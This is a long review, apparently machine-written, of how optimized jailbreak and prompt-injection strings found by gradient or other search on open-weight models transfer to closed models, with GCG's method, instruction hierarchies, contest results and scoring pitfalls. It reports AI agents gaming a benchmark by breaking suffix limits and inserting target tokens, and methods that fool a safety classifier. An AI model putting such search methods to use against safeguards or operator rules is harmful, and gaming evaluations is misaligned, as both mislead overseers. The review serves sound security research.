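# Transfer of Optimized Attack Strings from Open-Weight to Closed Language Models

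## Open weights, closed models and the rules in a system prompt

Companies release large language models as either open-weight or closed models. With an open-weight model, such as those in Meta's Llama family, the company publishes the trained parameters, so anyone can download the model, run it and study its internals. With a closed model, the company keeps the parameters on its own servers and sells access through a product or a programming interface, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT and Anthropic does with Claude.

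An attacker who has downloaded a model can use a computer to search for text that makes the model break its instructions. The resulting optimized string often looks like gibberish, and it is called an adversarial suffix when the attacker adds it to the end of an ordinary request. Transfer happens when a string found on one model, the source model, also works on a different one, the target model. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, made the idea famous by reporting that strings from small open-weight models also worked on commercial chatbots. They tested whether the strings made models produce harmful content. A business that builds a product on a closed model must also worry about whether such a string would make the product ignore the business's own rules.

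### What a download gives an attacker

A language model handles text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks a next token based on these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The model computes the probabilities using its weights, which are numbers, usually billions of them, set during training.

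Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole passage. To measure how close a prompt is to working, an attacker can choose the opening words of the reply they want and compute how probable the model makes those words, given the prompt. Zou and colleagues used the negative logarithm of that probability as their loss, the quantity a search is meant to minimize. The loss is 0 when the probability is 1 and grows as the wanted reply becomes less likely.

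The gradient estimates how much the loss would change if a token in the attack text were swapped for another. With an attack text of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 640,000 possible single swaps, far too many to try one by one at every step. One gradient calculation ranks them all roughly, and the attacker then runs the most promising swaps through the model to check them. The calculation works backward from the model's output to its input and needs the weights at every layer, so only someone who has the weights can do it.

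A commercial interface reveals much less than downloaded weights, because the customer only sends and receives text. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, says that OpenAI may insert messages its customers do not know about, and that customers may never receive the reasoning some models generate before they answer. An outsider therefore cannot reconstruct the full input, let alone compute slopes through the network. Downloaded weights also let an attacker run millions of trials on their own hardware, where no company keeps logs or closes accounts.

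Security researchers call work with the weights and gradients white-box, and work with inputs and outputs alone black-box.

### Whose instructions count

Suppose a furniture shop builds its website's assistant on a closed model. The company that trained the model is the developer, the shop is the operator, and the customer is the user. The shop writes its instructions in the system prompt, a block of text that the model receives before the conversation starts and that the customer normally does not see. The shop instructs the assistant to help customers choose furniture and never to offer discounts.

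A customer who asks for answers in Spanish should get them, since nothing in the shop's instructions stands in the way. A customer who asks for 20% off should not get it. And if the shop itself had told the assistant to explain how to build a bomb, the developer's prohibition should win over the shop's instruction. (OpenAI's documents call the operator the "developer", which is confusing, since OpenAI develops the model.)

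A language model follows this ordering only as far as its training has inclined it to, and nothing in its design guarantees that it will. The model receives the shop's text, the customer's text and any web pages as one sequence of tokens, with special tokens that mark where each message starts and what kind it is. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a computer on which every program, including a stranger's, runs with full privileges. Operating systems solved that problem by enforcing levels of access.

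Wallace and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, set out to produce the right tendency. Their ranking puts the system prompt above the user's messages and the user's messages above third-party text such as search results. They then built two sorts of training example:

- For instructions that fit with the higher-ranked ones, they took a compound request, such as a 20-line poem in Spanish, split it into pieces, and scattered the pieces across the ranks. The model learned to answer as if the whole request had come from the top.
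- For instructions that conflict, they trained the model to give the answer it would have given had the lower-ranked instruction never appeared, or to refuse where that was impossible.

Language models wrote many of the conflicting examples. For web browsing, the team also trained a language model as an attacker, rewarding it whenever the text it planted in search results misled the target model.

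They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on this material and compared it with a copy trained only on the ordinary data. Robustness rose on all of their main tests, by as much as 63% on attempts to extract the system prompt. Merely describing the ranking in the system prompt helped much less. The new model also refused or ignored harmless requests more often than it should have on two test sets that the team had designed to resemble attacks or to probe the system prompt. More important for transfer, none of the test attacks came from gradient search. They came from online games, public collections of jailbreaks, hand-written injections and language models. The team expected their models to remain vulnerable to powerful adversarial attacks.

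Later documents kept the idea and added ranks. The 2025 Model Spec ranks root rules, which nobody can override, above OpenAI's system-level rules, followed by the operator's instructions, the user's instructions, and defaults that context alone can displace. Tool outputs and quoted text have no authority unless someone higher up grants it. OpenAI replaced that version on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the new version as organized around five values. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged.

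The constitution Anthropic publishes for its Claude models also places Anthropic above operators and operators above users, but it says that this is not a strict hierarchy and that users have some entitlements operators cannot take away. A test that counts every departure from a system prompt as a failure would therefore penalize Claude for some behavior that Anthropic wants.

Such documents describe an aim, and OpenAI admitted in the 2025 version that its production models did not yet fully meet it. There is still good reason to think the ranking has some influence on how the models behave. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that even ordinary training data teaches models the ranking, because the text after a system prompt in that data nearly always follows the prompt. But the same paper points to attacks that forge the markers between messages, so that text from a web page appears to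 have a higher rank. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which proposes a five-level ranking, still treats failures to rank instructions as a problem in nearly every kind of deployment.

### Three different failures

Studies of attacks often group together failures that a shop owner would consider different. In one case, a customer talks a furniture shop's assistant into explaining how to make a weapon. The developer trained the model to refuse such requests, and input that gets past this training is called a jailbreak. In another case, the customer talks the assistant into a discount. Developers don't forbid discounts, so the customer has only gotten past a rule in the shop's system prompt. In a third case, someone hides instructions in a product review. The assistant reads the review while answering a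 customer's innocent question, then sends that customer's order history to a stranger.

Wallace and colleagues call the last two prompt injection, which is direct when the user types it and indirect when it arrives in outside content. They also observe that a jailbreak often conflicts with no earlier instruction, because the prohibition comes from the model's training rather than the conversation. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec now makes a similar distinction in its list of risks, between manipulation by third parties and harmful instructions from users or operators.

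Success at one of these may not carry over to the others, partly because of what the attacker optimized for. Zou and colleagues searched for suffixes that made a model open its reply by agreeing to a harmful request and repeating it. Such a suffix has to overcome a trained refusal. A discount isn't harmful, so the discount rule involves no trained refusal of that kind, and the suffix may not help break it. The system prompts also differ. The example prompt that Zou and colleagues give contains one generic line asking for helpful and harmless answers, whereas a real shop's system prompt may run to pages, and every added token changes the calculation that the search tuned the suffix to exploit.

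The difference can also favor the attacker. Developers train models on many refusals of weapon requests, but they can't train on every rule that every shop will write, so a model has to apply the discount rule after reading it once. The attacker also needs less from the model, because a single sentence of agreement is enough to do damage, while a useful answer about weapons has to be long and correct.

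An attacker who hides instructions in outside text cannot choose what the customer asks, and the hidden text ranks below the operator's and customer's instructions. But the operator wants the assistant to read outside text and act on it, which helps the attacker.

A public contest in the spring of 2025 gives some idea of how far the rates can diverge. The security company Gray Swan AI ran it with the UK AI Security Institute, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results. Nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 simulated deployments, each with its own policies. They wrote the attacks by hand, so the figures are not evidence about optimized strings. The contest measured the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful, per user session.

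| Policy the attacker broke | Direct attack | Indirect attack |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All categories | 5.7% | 27.1% |

The text with the least authority caused the most harm. The scenarios in the two columns are not identical, which may explain some of the gap but is unlikely to explain all of the ninefold difference for prohibited actions. A jailbreak rate does not estimate the figures in either column.

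Some evidence suggests instead that the failures share a cause. Wallace and colleagues deliberately left jailbreaks out of their training data, and resistance to jailbreaks still rose by over 30%. According to their appendix, however, they placed the jailbreak text in the system prompt, which has the highest rank, so the gain cannot come from the model giving the user's words less weight. The training may have made the model more likely to refuse any text that resembles an attack, which would be consistent with its refusal of some harmless requests.

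### From full access to one blind attempt

What an attacker can do depends on what comes back from the model. The range runs roughly as follows.

| Access | What the attacker gets | How the attack improves |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Every internal number, gradients included | One calculation roughly ranks all possible swaps |
| Output probabilities | The likelihood of possible next tokens | The attacker can score each candidate but must guess which to try |
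| Repeated queries | Replies only | The attacker rewrites after each failure |
| One blind attempt | Nothing until the attack has already worked or failed | It cannot |

Strictly speaking, transfer is the step from the top row to the bottom row. The attacker optimizes a string on a source model with full access, then tries it on a target model that was not used in the search. The transfer rate is the share of test cases in which the string works on the target. Researchers also want to know whether a string is universal, meaning that it works on many different requests, but a string can be universal on its source model and still fail on all others.

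Published figures often do not fit a single row of the table. If a researcher tries ten strings on a closed model and reports the best, the target's responses have been used to select the string, so the test belongs in the row for repeated queries. The same applies to ASR@10, which counts a case as broken if any of ten attempts works. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then at least one of *k* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. An attack that works one time in twenty therefore has a 40% chance of working at least once in ten tries and a 99% chance in a hundred. Real attempts are not independent, since a string that fails once will often fail again, but more attempts still raise the chance of at least one success.

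The success rate in the 2025 contest depends heavily on how it is counted. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded about 62,000 times, a rate of 3.4%. The average rate per session was 12.7%. Yet participants succeeded repeatedly against every model on every behavior the organizers had chosen.

That last figure reflects what an adaptive attacker can do. Participants had a month and $171,800 in prizes to compete for, and they saw the result of each attempt immediately, so they could adapt their approach to each model. The organizers later made a fixed benchmark from 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models, two of which had not been in the contest. With one query per behavior, the attacks succeeded on 20% to 60% of behaviors, depending on the model, and with ten queries the rate was close to 100% for most models.

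These rates are high for a fixed set, partly because every attack in it had already beaten some model. More often, fixed sets underestimate how vulnerable a model is. A frozen attack cannot respond to a refusal, so a model with a low attack success rate may still be easy to break for someone who can adapt. Fixed sets also become less informative over time, because developers can train models to resist known attacks. The contest's organizers planned to keep their leaderboard private to prevent this, but a string printed in a research paper has no such protection. If a developer trains the next model to refuse it, its transfer rate will fall even if a fresh search would break that model just as easily.

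## How an attack string is found on an open model

The best-known way to find an attack string is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a search method that Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023 and dozens of later methods modify. The attacker writes a harmful request and adds a suffix of arbitrary tokens. The search then changes the suffix one token at a time over a few hundred steps, without changing the request.

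### The loss and the search step

With *x* for everything the model reads, suffix included, and *y* for the opening words the attacker wants in the reply, the loss that the search lowers is

L(*x*) = −log *p*(*y* | *x*)

For *y*, Zou and colleagues chose an opening that agrees to the request and repeats it. They left the rest of the reply open because they expected a model that had started this way to carry on. They decided against a complete harmful answer because most requests have many possible answers, and the model may be far more likely to give a different one. They also decided against using only the first word, because a suffix could make "Sure" more likely without helping the attacker, for example by telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke.

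Each step of the search then goes as follows:

1. The attacker computes the gradient to get a rough estimate for every possible swap.
2. For each position, the attacker makes a shortlist of the replacements with the best estimates, then draws a random batch of swaps from all the shortlists.
3. The attacker runs each altered suffix through the model to get its exact loss.
4. The suffix with the lowest loss in the batch becomes the starting point for the next step.

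The third step is necessary because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, while replacing a token is a large one. Suppose the loss reduction estimated from the gradient is 0.9 for one swap and 0.5 for another. When the attacker runs both, the first might raise the loss by 0.2 and the second might lower it by 0.4, so the search keeps the second.

An older method called AutoPrompt works almost the same way as GCG, except that it picks one position first and tests replacements only there. Zou and colleagues found that this difference mattered a lot when they tried to make models print exact harmful sentences, giving both methods the same number of model runs per step. On Vicuna-7B, an open-weight chatbot with 7 billion parameters, GCG succeeded for 88% of the sentences and AutoPrompt for 25%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the figures were 57% and 3%.

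### Many requests and several models

A suffix optimized for one request may not work on another. To find a universal string, the attacker searches for the single suffix with the lowest total loss across many requests. Zou and colleagues got better results when they started with one request and added another only after the current suffix worked on all the earlier ones.

Zou et al. (2023) optimized one suffix over 25 harmful requests. On 100 new requests, it worked 98% of the time on Vicuna and 84% on Llama-2. Running a separate search for each request on Llama-2 succeeded only 56% of the time, even though each search had an easier job. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) later reported a much smaller gain of the same kind, from 23.0% to 24.1%. It suggests that optimizing over several tasks at once can help the search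 escape dead ends.

The attacker can add up losses over several source models in the same way. Imagine two candidate suffixes and two models:

| Candidate | Probability of the wanted opening, model 1 | Probability, model 2 | Loss, model 1 | Loss, model 2 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 4.61 | 5.12 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.39 | 1.61 | 3.00 |

The joint search keeps B, although A is more than twice as likely to work on model 1, because it adds the logarithms of the probabilities. This ranks candidates by the product of their probabilities, which is 0.006 for A and 0.05 for B. Averaging the probabilities would instead favor A, by 0.305 to 0.225. Adding logarithms heavily penalizes a candidate that almost never works on one of the models, however well it does on the other.

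This matters to an attacker whose real target is a third model. Candidate A probably exploits a quirk of model 1, while candidate B must rely on something the two models share, which the third model may also have. Zou and colleagues optimized suffixes jointly on two sizes of Vicuna, and in one run also on two sizes of the Guanaco model, before reporting success on closed models.

They also had a technical reason for their choice of source models. The attacker can add gradients from two models only if both split text into the same tokens, so that the thousandth entry in one vocabulary is the same piece of text as the thousandth in the other. In practice this favors closely related models, which are also likely to share quirks that a commercial model lacks.

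### When the model agrees and then does not help

The GCG loss measures how a reply begins, not whether the rest of it gives the attacker what they want. For *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) ran 800 GCG attacks, using 50 harmful requests, on Llama-2, Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2, and labeled every reply by hand. About 90% of the attacks on each model failed. Llama-2 mostly refused outright. Gemma-2 rarely refused, but gave the opening the attacker wanted and then stopped short or wrote something useless. In one reply printed in the paper, a model answers a question about planting a bomb with gardening advice.

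As optimization lowered the loss, outright refusals became rarer, but incomplete and useless answers took their place, and more than 80% of attacks still failed. Zhu and colleagues then inserted the opening that the search was trying to produce directly into the model's reply, which is equivalent to a perfect search with a loss of zero, and the failure rate was still high.

They also found that the standard opening does not suit every model. Llama-3 seldom begins a reply with "Sure" but often begins with "Here", and starting the target with "Here" was enough to lower the loss and raise the success rate. When they chose openings for each model, favoring ones the model was already fairly likely to give and that led to complete answers, GCG's success rate on Llama-3 rose from 16% to 70%. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) went further by picking a new target in every round from the replies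 the model might actually give to the current prompt.

The same gap affects published success rates. Zhu and colleagues tested three commonly used automatic judges and found that they counted many of the useless replies as successes. On Gemma-2, hand labels gave a success rate of 10%, while the automatic figure was near 40%. Rates from that period may therefore be too high, especially for newer models, which more often agree to a request and then don't fulfill it.

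### Breaking a rule or triggering an action

All of those tests concerned harmful requests. A compliant opening is an even poorer target when the attacker wants the model to break an operator's rule. If a customer asks the furniture shop's assistant for 20% off, the assistant may agree to look into it and then explain that the shop has no discounts. The attacker has to target the violation itself, such as a sentence that grants the discount, and that sentence is different for every rule.

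In *Can LLMs Follow Simple Rules?* (2023), Mu, Chen and colleagues ran GCG this way. They wrote 14 scenarios with 19 rules in total. Some rules forbid an action, such as revealing a password, and others require one, such as giving a fixed reply to a certain message. A short program checks whether each answer follows the rules, so no judge has to interpret it.

For a prohibition, the team used the secret or forbidden word as the target. For a requirement, they usually used a sentence in which the model accepts the user's conflicting instruction. A real attacker would not know the shop's password, but could search against invented passwords and hope the suffix also works on the real one. Mu and colleagues imitated this by drawing new passwords and names at every step of the search, and again for each of the 15 tests of each suffix. The table gives the share of tests in which the model kept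 the rule.

| Model | Prohibitions kept, no suffix | Prohibitions kept, with suffix | Requirements kept, no suffix | Requirements kept, with suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna v1.5 7B | 69.6% | 17.0% | 60.7% | 38.7% |
| Llama-2 7B Chat | 38.5% | 14.1% | 14.7% | 10.7% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 40.7% | 19.3% | 20.7% | 15.3% |

The suffixes clearly made the models break rules more often, especially prohibitions. Llama-2 and Mistral already broke most of the rules when the user simply asked, so their failure rates had little room to rise, and Vicuna's results give the best idea of what the search can do. By default, the benchmark puts the rules in the first user message rather than the system prompt, but the models' overall scores changed little when Mu and colleagues moved the rules to a system prompt.

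The 2024 paper *Logicbreaks* reports much less success. Its researchers put unusual rules in system prompts so that safety training would have little influence on the outcome. They ran GCG on five of these and in four cases found no suffix that made the model drop its rules. A single ordinary handwritten sentence worked on all the examples, so an attacker who had one would have little reason to run the search. Five examples are too few to say how GCG does against such rules in general, and a longer search or a better target might have succeeded.

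An attack string is harder to find when the attacker wants the model to act, which an assistant does through tool calls. These are short structured commands that name a function, such as sending an email, and fill in its details, such as the address. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, point out that a model can become more willing to comply without becoming more likely to make the right call. An attempt succeeds only if the function and all its details are correct, and nearly all random strings fail. Every failure gives the search the same result, even if one came much closer than another.

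A sentence of agreement that names the specific action can be a better target than the exact command. Hofer and colleagues tested both in AgentDojo, a simulated office and bank in which an agent reads outside text that may hide an attacker's instructions. GCG succeeded about 13% of the time with a plain sentence announcing the action and about 5% of the time with the exact command. The researchers explain that a command takes many tokens and that small errors break it.

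Another remedy is to drop the fixed target and reward replies for what they do. *Pair-Aware Optimization* (2026) compares ordinary GCG with a reward-based version on a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents with tools. Against the open model Qwen3-8B, ordinary GCG succeeded in 76.7% of cases and the reward-based version in 85.2%. Ordinary GCG did far better here than in AgentDojo, probably because these tasks resemble jailbreaks, where the main obstacle is refusal and an attacker who gets the model to agree has nearly succeeded.

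### Searching without gradients

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes all of these attacks as the same loop. The attacker proposes candidates, scores them, selects the best, and uses those to propose the next ones. GCG needs gradients only to propose candidates, so an attacker can replace that step and keep the rest.

The simplest replacement for the gradient is random search, in which a program changes tokens at random and keeps the change that lowers the loss most. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) compared a basic version of random search with GCG on harmful requests to Llama-2, allowing each the same number of model evaluations. Random search succeeded on 42% of requests and GCG on 45%, a difference well within the margin of error.

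Their full method reached 80%, mainly because they stopped relying on the lowest loss alone. They saved candidates throughout the search and picked a varied set, half for low loss and half from different stages. They then tested which ones produced harmful answers on the source model. This fits what Zhu and colleagues found about the loss.

Random search still requires the model's output probabilities, which closed models often do not provide. But it does not add up gradients across models, so the source models no longer need to share a tokenizer. This let Nurlanov and colleagues optimize one string on Llama-2, Vicuna and Qwen together.

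An evolutionary search keeps a pool of candidate texts instead of a single text. The program alters or combines them, scores the results and discards the lowest-scoring ones. Some versions start from jailbreaks that people have written, and some use a language model to alter the texts.

In a third kind of search, a language model writes the whole attack in ordinary prose and revises it based on the results. In Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), a common example, an attacker model writes several versions of an attack, a second model scores the target's responses, and the program continues only from the most promising versions. The search needs only the target's responses. Hofer and colleagues found that the resulting text often read like an official notice or an administrator's order, whereas GCG had surrounded the same instruction with gibberish. They also found that the attacker model may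 refuse to help, a problem GCG does not have. Sometimes the model wrote an injection that warned the target not to trust the injection.

The next table compares these searches on one task, making the open model Qwen3-4B follow instructions hidden in outside text in AgentDojo.

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Plain instruction, no search | 11.2% |
| Instruction surrounded by random characters | 9.7% |
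| GCG | 23.0% |
| Random changes to the best suffix so far | 30.0% |
| TAP, with GPT-5-mini writing the attacks | 36.6% |
| Evolutionary search | 40.0% |
| TAP, with GPT-5 writing the attacks | 44.6% |

Chen and colleagues ran the evolutionary search and the random changes, and the other figures come from Hofer and colleagues, so small differences mean little. But GCG did worse than every other search in the table, even though it was the only one that used the model's weights. It also took about an hour and a half per run on a high-end processor, while TAP took little more than half an hour. Chen and colleagues' own method, which trains an attacker model by reinforcement learning, reached 42.5%.

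Hofer and colleagues then tested whether the gradients were helping. They ran GCG on part of the benchmark with random proposals instead of gradient-based ones, leaving everything else unchanged. The random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the normal version about 25%. They conclude that the loss for this task is too irregular for gradients to guide the search well. If that is right, unlimited private trials on a downloaded model help the attacker more than its gradients do.

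### Search algorithms designed by AI agents

*Claudini* (2026) provides strong evidence on the other side, though its main subject is the use of AI agents to design better search algorithms. The main agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, wrote programs that search for attack strings rather than writing the strings itself. It had the code and results of 33 existing methods, access to a computing cluster, and a fixed computing budget for each trial. It proposed an algorithm, programmed it, ran it, studied the result and tried again, about a hundred times in the central experiment.

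The goal in that experiment was to make a model output ten randomly chosen tokens. Random tokens have no meaning that a clever prompt could exploit, so the test measures little besides how well an algorithm searches. The agent developed its algorithms on Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. The researchers then tested them on new token sequences and on two models not used in development. The table shows the average loss (lower is better) for ordinary GCG, for the best existing method after automatic tuning (a GCG variant called I-GCG), and for the agent's two best algorithms.

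| Model | GCG | Tuned I-GCG | Claude v53 | Claude v82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.62 | 2.24 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.15 | 3.16 | 4.17 | 4.49 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.04 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 2.33 |
| Gemma-2-2B (held out) | 1.78 | 1.86 | 0.67 | 1.41 |
| Llama-3-8B (held out) | 3.55 | 2.01 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| Average | 4.43 | 2.51 | 1.85 | 1.85 |

The agent's two algorithms did best on average, and they led by a wide margin on Llama-3-8B, which the agent had not used in development. On Llama-2, however, both did slightly worse than ordinary GCG, although the agent had developed them using that model. On Gemma-2-2B, an existing method called ADC reached 0.27 without tuning and beat them both.

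Methods that search without gradients did poorly on the same test. The random search of Nurlanov and colleagues averaged a loss of 13.0, about three times that of GCG. The researchers had removed features designed for jailbreaking from several methods, and they caution that a low rank here does not make a method weak in practice. The AgentDojo results may differ because many different strings can push a model toward agreeing, so a random search can find one, while very few strings produce ten exact tokens. If so, gradients would matter most to an attacker who needs precise words.

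The algorithms also worked on realistic attacks. Meta-SecAlign-70B is an open model that Meta trained to ignore instructions in untrusted text. The researchers tried to make it output a single chosen word instead of answering the user, on 50 new instructions. The best algorithms from Claude and from a second agent, Kimi K2.6, succeeded every time, compared with 82% for the best tuned existing method. In separate runs, Claude designed algorithms to fool GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that labels messages as safe or unsafe. The better of the two got 80% of new questions about weapons of mass destruction labeled safe, while the best existing method got 48%.

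The researchers tested no closed models. The algorithms carried over from one open model to another, but each still needed the new model's gradients to produce its strings. A better search on an open model could yield strings that work on more models or strings that are more closely fitted to that one model, and these experiments do not show which.

The agents also invented little from scratch. They mostly combined parts of published methods and adjusted the settings, and their new ideas were mainly ways to restart a search that had stopped improving. When Claude began with only GCG and an internet connection, its best loss in development was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the whole library. The researchers suspect that their setup held the agents back and regard the results as a lower bound on what such agents can do.

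The agents also cheated. Late in one run, Claude stopped improving its algorithm and instead made the suffix longer than allowed, searched for random starting points that happened to work well, and started each search from the previous best answer. Its score on the development question improved a lot, but these tricks did not help on new questions. An agent running on GPT-5.5 found within eight attempts that it could put the wanted tokens directly into the starting prompt, and the researchers had to tell it to stop.

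## The first transfer results and the attempts to repeat them

Zou and colleagues published their transfer results in July 2023. Their paper cites earlier work by others in which about half of a small set of prompts, optimized on GPT-2 to produce toxic text, also worked on davinci-002, a later OpenAI model. But nobody had shown that a single computer-generated string could work on many requests and on several companies' chatbots.

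All the experiments described below tested jailbreaks. None of them tested whether a string could break an operator's rule.

### The closed-model results of 2023

The team made three strings, two from separate runs on Vicuna models and one from a run on Vicuna and Guanaco models together. They also joined the three into one long string, then tried all four on 388 harmful requests not used in the search. The table gives the percentage of requests for which the attack worked.

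| What the attacker sent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Request and a plain instruction to start by agreeing | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna strings | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Vicuna and Guanaco string | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three strings joined | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
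| Success if any of the four worked | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

No string was best on every model. The string optimized on Vicuna and Guanaco did far better on Claude 1 than the Vicuna strings did, but slightly worse on GPT-4. The joined string was by far the best on GPT-3.5 but did worse than the shorter ones on GPT-4, which often responded to such a long stretch of gibberish by asking the user what they meant. Claude 2 resisted almost every attack, though the team suspected that a filter in Claude's chat interface was stopping some requests before they reached the model.

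The paper's text gives slightly different figures from its table: 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4 in one place, and "up to 84%" for the two models in another. The differences are too small to change the overall finding.

PaLM-2 was scored differently from the other models. The team set the GPT and Claude models to give the same reply every time, but PaLM-2's replies varied, so they collected eight for each request and counted a success if any of them was harmful. The 36.1% for the Vicuna and Guanaco string is therefore the share of requests that drew at least one harmful reply. The share of replies that were harmful could be as low as 4.5%, if each of those requests drew only one. In the last row, a success on PaLM-2 required only one harmful reply out of up to 32 per request.

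One member of the team also spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, which brought the success rate close to 100%. This is no longer pure transfer, since a person was reacting to the target's refusals, but it shows that some of the failed requests needed little extra work to succeed.

### Three ways to count the same attempts

The table above mixes several scoring rules, and later papers use others. Suppose an attacker finds three strings on an open model and tries each of them on the same five requests to a closed model:

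| String | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Request 4 | Request 5 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | works | works | works | fails | fails | 60% |
| B | fails | works | fails | works | fails | 40% |
| C | fails | works | fails | fails | fails | 20% |

A paper could call any of three figures the transfer rate for these 15 attempts. Six attempts worked, so the average rate is 40%. The best string has a rate of 60%. At least one string worked on four of the five requests, so the any-string rate is 80%.

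An attacker who picks a string at random should expect the average rate. The best-string rate applies to an attacker who already knows which string to use. If the attacker learned this by trying all three on the closed model, 60% is probably too high for new requests, because string A may have done well on these five by chance. The any-string rate applies to an attacker who can send every request three times, once with each string.

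Real results can be even more spread out. In *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) tried each of 50 strings on the same 50 requests to OpenAI's o1-mini. Of the 2,500 attempts, 538 worked, or about 22%. The best single string worked on 54% of requests, and for 88% of requests at least one string worked.

### Baselines and judges

GPT-4 answered 8.0% of the 388 harmful requests without any attack, so the Vicuna and Guanaco string raised its rate by 21.1 percentage points, to 29.1%. That was only 16 points higher than the rate with the plain instruction to start by agreeing, which needs no search. On GPT-3.5, the same string added over 40 points by either comparison.

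In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) report only how many percentage points the string adds to the attack success rate, and they count a decrease as zero.

The rate also depends on how replies are judged harmful. Zou and colleagues counted a success when the model made a reasonable attempt to carry out the request, which sometimes took human judgment. According to Meade and colleagues, their automatic check searched each reply for phrases typical of refusals, such as "I cannot", and counted the reply as a success if it found none.

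Such a check can count a failed attack as a success or a successful attack as a failure. Meade and colleagues print a model's reply to a request for shoplifting instructions. The model agrees at once but then gives advice on how to *avoid* stealing, such as writing a shopping list and sticking to it. The printed part contains no refusal phrase, so the check would count it as a successful attack. But the list of refusal phrases includes "illegal", so a complete set of burglary instructions would count as a refusal if it mentioned that burglary is illegal.

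*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the size of the error by attacking three open models directly, without transfer, and scoring the replies both by refusal phrases and by asking GPT-4o whether they were harmful.

| Model attacked | Success by refusal phrases | Success by GPT-4o's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 93.3% | 62.6% |
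| Llama-3.2-1B | 68.7% | 39.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | not usable | 4.0% |

The phrase check failed on GPT-OSS-20B, which writes out its reasoning and rarely uses the standard phrases. A lenient judge can also make a new method look better than it is. Tan and colleagues tried a version of GCG that sometimes accepts a worse swap to escape dead ends. On Llama-3.2-1B, it raised the phrase-based rate to 73.6% but made no clear difference when GPT-4o was the judge.

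They conclude that larger models resist GCG better. But the three models they compared come from different developers, and one of them reasons before it answers, so size is only one possible explanation.

Stricter judges also differ from one another. Huang and colleagues scored one set of attacks with two language models trained to recognize harmful replies. On GPT-4o, the success rate was 44% with the first judge and 56% with the second. On GPT-4, the first judge gave the higher rate, 32% compared with 26%. A ten-point gap between two papers may therefore come entirely from their judges.

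### Thirteen open models

Meade and colleagues tested whether GCG strings are as universal as people believed. They repeated the search on the same source models as in 2023: Vicuna-7B alone, two sizes of Vicuna, and Vicuna with Guanaco. They made three new strings from each group and tried them on 13 open models. For the main comparison, they used the same 25 requests as in the search, which should have made success easier.

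Strings from two of the three groups had some effect on MPT-7B-Chat, and the strings optimized only on Vicuna had some effect on Guanaco-7B. But the mean gain was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and one version of Starling-7B. Since the team counted negative changes as zero, this means that none of the nine strings helped on those three models.

Those three models had gone through preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Six of the 13 models had this kind of safety training, and strings transferred especially badly to them. The other seven had mostly learned to refuse by imitating example answers.

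Meade and colleagues then studied imitation more closely by training a base Llama-2 model on the replies of the Llama-2 chat model. The copy refused plain harmful requests almost as reliably as the original, but GCG broke it within the first few steps of the search, whereas the original was slow and difficult to break. A model's refusal rate on direct requests is therefore a poor guide to how well it will resist an optimized string.

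Their setup leaves some doubt about how much of this is due to preference training. They gave the Llama-2 and Starling models a long system prompt against producing harmful content, while Vicuna and Guanaco got a short, general one. OpenChat-3.5 had no preference training for safety, but it got the long prompt and also resisted. Huang and colleagues mention an attack whose success rate rose from 0% to 32% when they removed the system prompt. The system prompt can't be the whole explanation, though, because the Gemma models resisted without one.

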